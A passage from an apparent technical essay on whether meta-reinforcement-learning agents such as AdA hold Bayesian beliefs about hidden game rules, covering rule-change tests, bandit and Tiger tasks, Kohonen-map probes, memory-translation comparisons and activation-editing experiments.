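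In every training game, A can never succeed and then fail, so the Bayesian account does not predict what the agent will do after seeing this, just as it made no prediction when all three familiar pairs failed. One network might start exploring again, while another might repeat A until the episode ends.

However, the objection applies mainly to what the agent does after its first failure. If researchers insert a memory from a game that looks the same, everything the agent sees is consistent with its training until its first attempt fails. That attempt is therefore a fair test of whether the agent uses what its memory contains. When testing how well AdA recovers afterwards, only success would be informative, because an agent that recovers from a kind of change it never practised must have generalised beyond its training.

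Moving the objects raises a similar problem, because every trial in AdA's training started from the same layout. Looking first where an object used to be is sensible, but AdA should also be able to handle finding one in a new place, because players often move objects during a trial. Researchers could watch what AdA does when it reaches the old position and the object is gone. It has learned more than a route if it searches elsewhere for the same type of object and uses it correctly.

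An agent can be fairly tested on rule changes only if it has trained on them. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) provide a small-scale example in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They trained recurrent agents on two-armed bandits in which each arm switches at random between two states with different chances of paying out. The agents never see these states, so they have to infer from recent rewards whether an arm has changed. In all three versions of the task, the agents came close to the best possible return.

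The belief update for such a task has one extra step. Before the agent takes account of its latest observation, it allows for the possibility that the task has changed:

$$b'(m') \;\propto\; P(o \mid m', a) \sum_m T(m' \mid m)\, b(m)$$

Here $T(m' \mid m)$ is the probability that task $m$ turns into task $m'$, and $P(o \mid m', a)$ is the probability of the observed outcome if $m'$ is now the task and the agent takes action $a$.

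Suppose that before each trial of the three-pair game there is a 10% chance that one of the other two pairs becomes the winner. After a success with A, the agent should assign A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for the next trial, so it should try A again. If A fails, B and C become equally likely, each with a probability of 0.475 after allowing for another possible change. The agent should then try B or C. If that fails too, the other has a probability of about 0.82. An agent trained on this version therefore has a clear response to failure, and researchers can compare its choices with the best ones.

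Researchers could train or fine-tune an agent in XLand 2.0 on episodes in which the hidden rules and the objects' positions sometimes change between trials, independently of each other and without warning. They would then freeze the weights and compare the agent on new games with a copy whose memory they clear before every trial.

These tests would need to score trials both with and without changes. In the three-pair example, an agent that remembers A will almost always fail in the first trial after a change, while the copy with no memory still has a 1/3 chance of succeeding. In trials without a change, the agent that remembers A succeeds every time. A test that counted only the trials just after a change would make the better learner look worse.

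An agent can fail to adapt fully to changes even when its training included them. Kuo and colleagues also used the Tiger problem, in which an agent chooses between a door hiding a treasure, with a reward of 10, and a door hiding a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent can first listen for the tiger, at a penalty of 1, but what it hears is not always right. In the hardest version, the tiger can move and the sounds are especially unreliable. A standard recurrent agent trained with these changes still fell short of the best possible return. A failure after a rule change could therefore mean that the agent needs more or better training on changes, rather than that it has a fixed policy.

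### What the 2021 agent's network represents

Researchers can also look for remembered information directly in an agent's network. The Open-Ended Learning Team used Kohonen networks to do this for the 2021 agent. A Kohonen network makes a two-dimensional map of the agent's network activity, using reference points arranged on a disc. Training adjusts these points so that neighbouring ones stand for similar patterns of activity.

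The team collected 30,000 episodes and made separate maps for the LSTM, the goal-attention module, and the part of the network that encodes the goal. For each point on a map, it calculated how often a property, such as holding an object, was true when the network's activity was closest to that point. It then tried to predict the property from the map, and counted the property as present if the predictions reached 80% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for states with the property and states without it, so random guessing scores 50%.

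The LSTM map showed whether the agent was holding an object and whether the episode had just begun. The maps also showed whether the goal was currently satisfied, even though the agent never observes its reward. They did not show the state of every predicate in the goal. The team took this as a sign that the agent concentrates on the option it is pursuing.

These maps support part of the earlier explanation of the three-cube puzzle, in which the agent shuffles the cubes until it recognises success. They do not show whether the agent also learned from its failures. The properties the team discusses concern the current scene, the goal, the time and expected reward. A more relevant property would be whether the agent had already tried the current arrangement. Even a clear signal for that would not show whether the agent used it when choosing its next move.

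### Comparing memory with Bayesian beliefs

Mikulik and colleagues made a stricter comparison, possible because they knew the optimal solution to each of their 14 small tasks. They gave a trained network and a Bayes-optimal agent exactly the same history and recorded both memories after every step. They then trained another network, $\phi$, to translate one memory into the other. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two memories at step $t$, the translation error over $T$ steps is

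$$D_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \phi(x_t) - y_t \rVert^2$$

A small error in translating one agent's memory into another's means that the first memory contains the information in the second. Mikulik and colleagues also checked whether the translated memory led to equally good predictions or actions. Two agents perform equivalent computations if translation works well in both directions by both measures.

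Translating memories from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well. In the other direction, the translated memories often led to noticeably different outputs, which is why the researchers suspect that the networks keep unnecessary details. In the three-pair game, an optimal agent that has failed with A and B believes that C must be right, whichever it tried first. A trained network may store the two orders differently, in which case its exact memory can't be recovered from the belief alone.

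On the bandit tasks, translation from untrained networks into optimal beliefs was often about as accurate as translation from trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network turns every history into a distinct pattern of activity. A powerful enough translator can then recover the correct beliefs from that pattern, although the network has never learned to use them. If researchers could read the winning pair from AdA's memory, they would therefore need to show that they could not do so equally well with an untrained network.

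Kuo and colleagues applied the same method to a wider range of tasks and found that agents can learn nearly optimal behaviour without a memory that closely matches optimal beliefs. They compared standard recurrent agents with agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward. On most of the tasks, both kinds of agent came close to the best possible return, but the predictive agents' memories matched the optimal beliefs more closely.

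In one of their tasks, the immediate reward for exploring is a misleading guide to its value. An agent has ten ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of 5 while the others give 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the best arm, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is best. The oracle gives 0.55 on average and a random ordinary arm gives 1.4, so pulling the oracle first sacrifices about 0.85 on average but can let the agent earn 5 on every later pull.

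The standard agent learned to pull the oracle arm first but then failed to use the answer consistently, so its first move alone was not good evidence that it was gathering information in order to learn. Describing AdA's early trials as "hypothesis-driven exploration" calls for similar caution. Researchers would need to show that the result of one attempt changes what AdA tries next.

The predictive agents did use the oracle's answer. They also did better than the standard agents after a small change to the Tiger problem. When the accuracy of the sounds rose from 70% in training to 80%, the predictive agents averaged a return of about −16 and the standard agents about −26. AdA also learns to predict rewards during training, but this does not show how closely its memory resembles a set of beliefs about the hidden rules.

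### Editing a memory to test its effect

Gibson and colleagues studied the circuits of small sequence predictors. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examines the mechanisms of reinforcement learning in a Transformer that learns planning tasks in context. This Transformer was trained with supervision, whereas AdA learned from reward, so the two agents could solve similar problems in different ways.

For AdA, the most convincing internal evidence would come from changing a specific piece of remembered information and observing the effect. Researchers could record AdA's memory over many episodes of games that look the same but have different winning pairs, then subtract the average memory when B wins from the average when C wins. Adding this difference to the memory of an agent that had just succeeded with B should make it try C next, while a random change of the same size should not.

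If the edit worked, it would show that AdA's choice depends on that information, which decoding alone cannot show. A failed edit would be harder to interpret, because AdA stores many past steps in every layer and could hold the same fact in many places. Editing only some of the copies might leave enough for AdA to keep choosing B.
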